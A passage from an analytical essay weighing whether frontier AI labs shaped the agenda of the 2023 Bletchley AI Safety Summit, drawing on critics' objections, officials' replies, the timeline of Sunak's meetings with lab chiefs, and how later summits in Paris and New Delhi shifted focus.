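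| Duties of developers: Michelle Donelan, British minister | Companies are making significant progress on safety policies | Those policies do not replace regulation |
| National policy: Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation should be proportionate | Governments must deal with existing harms too |
| International policy: Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate their research and testing | Cooperation should narrow global inequality |
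| Science: Angela McLean, British chief scientific adviser | Scientists should design the tests | Vendors should have to prove that their products are safe |

No chair came from a lab, although large technology companies had helped to found the Partnership on AI. If the labs had controlled the record, they would probably have kept any mention of a possible pause out of it. However, a non-binding summary can include critics' views with little consequence, so the summit's lasting results are more informative about the labs' influence.

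Clifford listed four outcomes of the Bletchley summit for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee: the Bletchley Declaration, a scientific report, the agreement on testing and two further summits. The Declaration covered societal harms as well as catastrophic ones, but none of the four outcomes set up work devoted to competition or employment. Clifford acknowledged that the small number of companies able to build frontier AI models had come up repeatedly in the discussions, and listed it among the questions left open.

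The labs' interests and the public's may well diverge on competition, so its absence from the agenda is some of the better evidence for the critics. But Britain's competition regulator was already studying foundation models, and ministers may have been content to leave the subject to it.

### The critics' case

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including the Trades Union Congress, sent Sunak an open letter. They argued that the event marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and concentrated on remote dangers. After governments had signed the Declaration, 11 organisations attending the summit published their own letter. Scientific American reports that they objected to the focus on future risks at the expense of discrimination, exploitation and lost jobs.

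Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which signed the second letter, feared that a narrow focus on long-term safety would distract policymakers from the effects AI was already having on people's rights. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who was at Bletchley, said the main discussions left out the workers who label the data models learn from. Those workers suffer harm while companies build a model, so testing the finished model will not reveal that harm.

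The strongest criticism came from Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, who told TIME that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and that the summit reflected it. She was mainly concerned about market power, and said that if industry set the tone, governments would regulate in ways that strengthened the leading companies. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told the delegates that a belief that bigger models are always better increases demand for chips, cloud computing and data, which only a few companies control. A summit that treats ever larger models as inevitable therefore helps those companies, even if it also discusses the dangers.

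Others suspected that the warnings served commercial interests. Peta Masters, a computer scientist, said in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* suggests that talk of catastrophe can, at its most cynical, be an attempt to protect market power, capture regulation and create hype.

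Clifford rejected the charge of capture. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had asked for safety testing from very large corporations and spared small firms, because whoever builds something unusually powerful "should face unusual scrutiny". This is a stronger answer to the claim that the government treated the labs leniently than to Kak's argument, because a rich company may accept a costly test if the same test would ruin a smaller rival. In 2023, though, the testing was voluntary and applied only to companies near the frontier, so it did not yet keep anyone out of the market.

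The dispute over openly published models is a better test of Kak's argument. Restrictions on publishing weights would have helped OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against Meta and Mistral. CSIS found delegates sceptical of open models and thought nearly all of this scepticism was directed at Meta's Llama 2. But Meta and Mistral also attended, and governments did not agree on any restrictions. The companies' interests conflicted, so "industry" could not have captured this part of the discussion as a single bloc.

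Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, went further. She told Scientific American that even a broad discussion of risks might help corporations, and that governments should start from people's rights. She said companies' eagerness to sign up to the risk-based approach had "immediately set off red flags". Her suspicion is understandable but hard to test, because a company's refusal to sign could have looked just as suspicious.

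Her alternative shows that officials had another way to describe the problem, and they also heard it at the summit. Schaake, who told the same magazine that policymaking should not be "an opportunity for capture by companies", chaired the roundtable on AI in society, which recorded threats to democracy and human rights. Kak noticed that the summit's scope seemed to have widened late in the process, and welcomed this. Officials who had fully adopted the labs' outlook would have had less reason to widen the scope or to have a critic chair a roundtable.

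The American government relied on the same companies for information as the British government did, yet Vice President Kamala Harris used a speech in London on the first day of the summit to argue for attention to present harms. She asked whether it is not existential for an older person to lose health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Contact with the labs evidently did not force a government to adopt one view of the risks. However, the American government had far more power over the labs than the British government did, so it could be blunter.

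### Whether Sunak raised the risk himself

TIME's account of the May 2023 meeting seems to count against the critics' view that the three chief executives persuaded Sunak to put AI's dangers on the agenda. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised them by saying that he wanted to talk about the risks, and asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

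The dates do not fit this account, because the meeting took place on 24 May and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement about extinction on 30 May. TIME also places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech of 12 June, and so before the statement was published. Sunak could have seen the text early, or asked about some other warning. More probably, TIME's two unnamed sources, who described the meeting some 20 months later, combined it with something that happened the following week.

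Despite the mistaken detail in the story, Sunak may well have raised the risks first. But even if he did, that would be little evidence of where his concern came from. In his June speech he said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us", and the chief executives were among the people giving such warnings. If he had learned to worry partly from them, he could have surprised them by raising the subject and still have been repeating their view.

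### Scientists, security officials and a national opportunity

Researchers outside the labs also issued warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in spring 2023 and began speaking publicly about the dangers. At a Chatham House event, Bengio, who had spent his career at a university, mentioned terrorists using AI and a study in which researchers had designed toxic chemicals with it. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, in which a drug-discovery program proposed more than 40,000 molecules that might be highly toxic. The program was a narrow system, not a frontier model. Some of the evidence for misuse therefore did not depend on what the labs said about their own products.

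Bengio contributed to the Taskforce, the discussion paper and the scientific report, so it is hard to argue that the government heard about catastrophic risk only from people with a commercial interest in AI. His involvement is weaker evidence that the government weighed all independent opinion fairly, because officials chose which scientists to promote, though they did include Narayanan, who was much more sceptical.

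Security officials had their own reasons to focus on misuse. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that private companies could not test properly for the worst biological and cyber threats because they did not know enough about them. The government had information on these threats that the labs lacked. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* compares AI with the internet, whose designers gave little thought to security, and argues that Bletchley could help to avoid a similar mistake. People who have spent their careers on cyber-attacks could draw that lesson without the labs' help.

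The same essay describes leading on AI safety as plainly in Britain's interest. Clifford thought the summit's biggest achievement was putting the subject on the international agenda. To lead, the government needed a topic on which other countries would follow it. Britain had Google DeepMind in London and a taskforce already at work, though it could not outspend the United States or match the size of the EU market.

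Ambition also made ministers want to stay close to the industry. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. Her remark is some evidence against the idea that ministers obeyed the labs out of fear. TIME also quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging company Signal, who thought the government was using Bletchley's wartime fame to get close to the American AI industry. Officials who wanted investment had a reason to choose an agenda that the companies could accept, whatever they believed about the risk of extinction.

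Any of these motives could have produced much the same agenda on its own. Scientists, security officials and lab staff all had reasons to emphasise weapons and loss of control, and ministers had reasons to listen to all of them. The dates show that lab staff helped to supply the vocabulary, but Britain might have held the same summit without them.

### What changed after Bletchley

The later summits provide a rough test of whether this dependence determined the agenda. The labs still controlled their models in 2025 and 2026, and the Institute still needed their permission. If dependence had set the agenda, it should have stayed much the same.

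The summits' agenda changed within 15 months of Bletchley. Clifford said just after Bletchley that South Korea and France had agreed to host on the understanding that theirs would be AI safety summits. Seoul largely kept to this. Paris renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a turn to "boosterism" that avoided the serious questions about very advanced AI. New Delhi's meeting was called the AI Impact Summit. Nadesalingam argues in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that the series has come to look like a showcase for companies selling AI, with academics sidelined.

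The Paris statement also covered subjects that critics had found missing at Bletchley, and its priorities included avoiding market concentration and shaping the future of work. Britain refused to sign, saying the text did not adequately address national security or global governance. Britain's security policy and its alliance with the United States explain the refusal at least as well as loyalty to the labs, the reason a critic might give. Britain had shown the same concern with security in 2023, and the United States also refused to sign.

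These changes suggest that the host's aims influenced each summit more than the labs' control of model access did. France wanted to promote Mistral and attract investment, while many of the countries at New Delhi wanted affordable AI more than tests for dangers they had not yet encountered. If the labs did establish their own definition of the problem in 2023, later hosts did not keep it.

The test is not decisive, because the Institute's dependence on the labs gave Britain a reason to please them that France and India did not have. The test is therefore better evidence about the summit series than about what British officials believed in 2023.

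Companies can also gain from either kind of agenda. Talk of catastrophe makes their products seem powerful and may lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow, while talk of adoption brings customers, data centres and public contracts. The labs may have preferred the first in 2023, when they wanted governments to trust them, and the second once they had more to sell. Nadesalingam blames commercial influence for pushing safety aside, whereas Kak blamed it for how Bletchley defined safety. Both could be right, so a change in the summits' agenda alone does not show whether the industry's influence grew or shrank.
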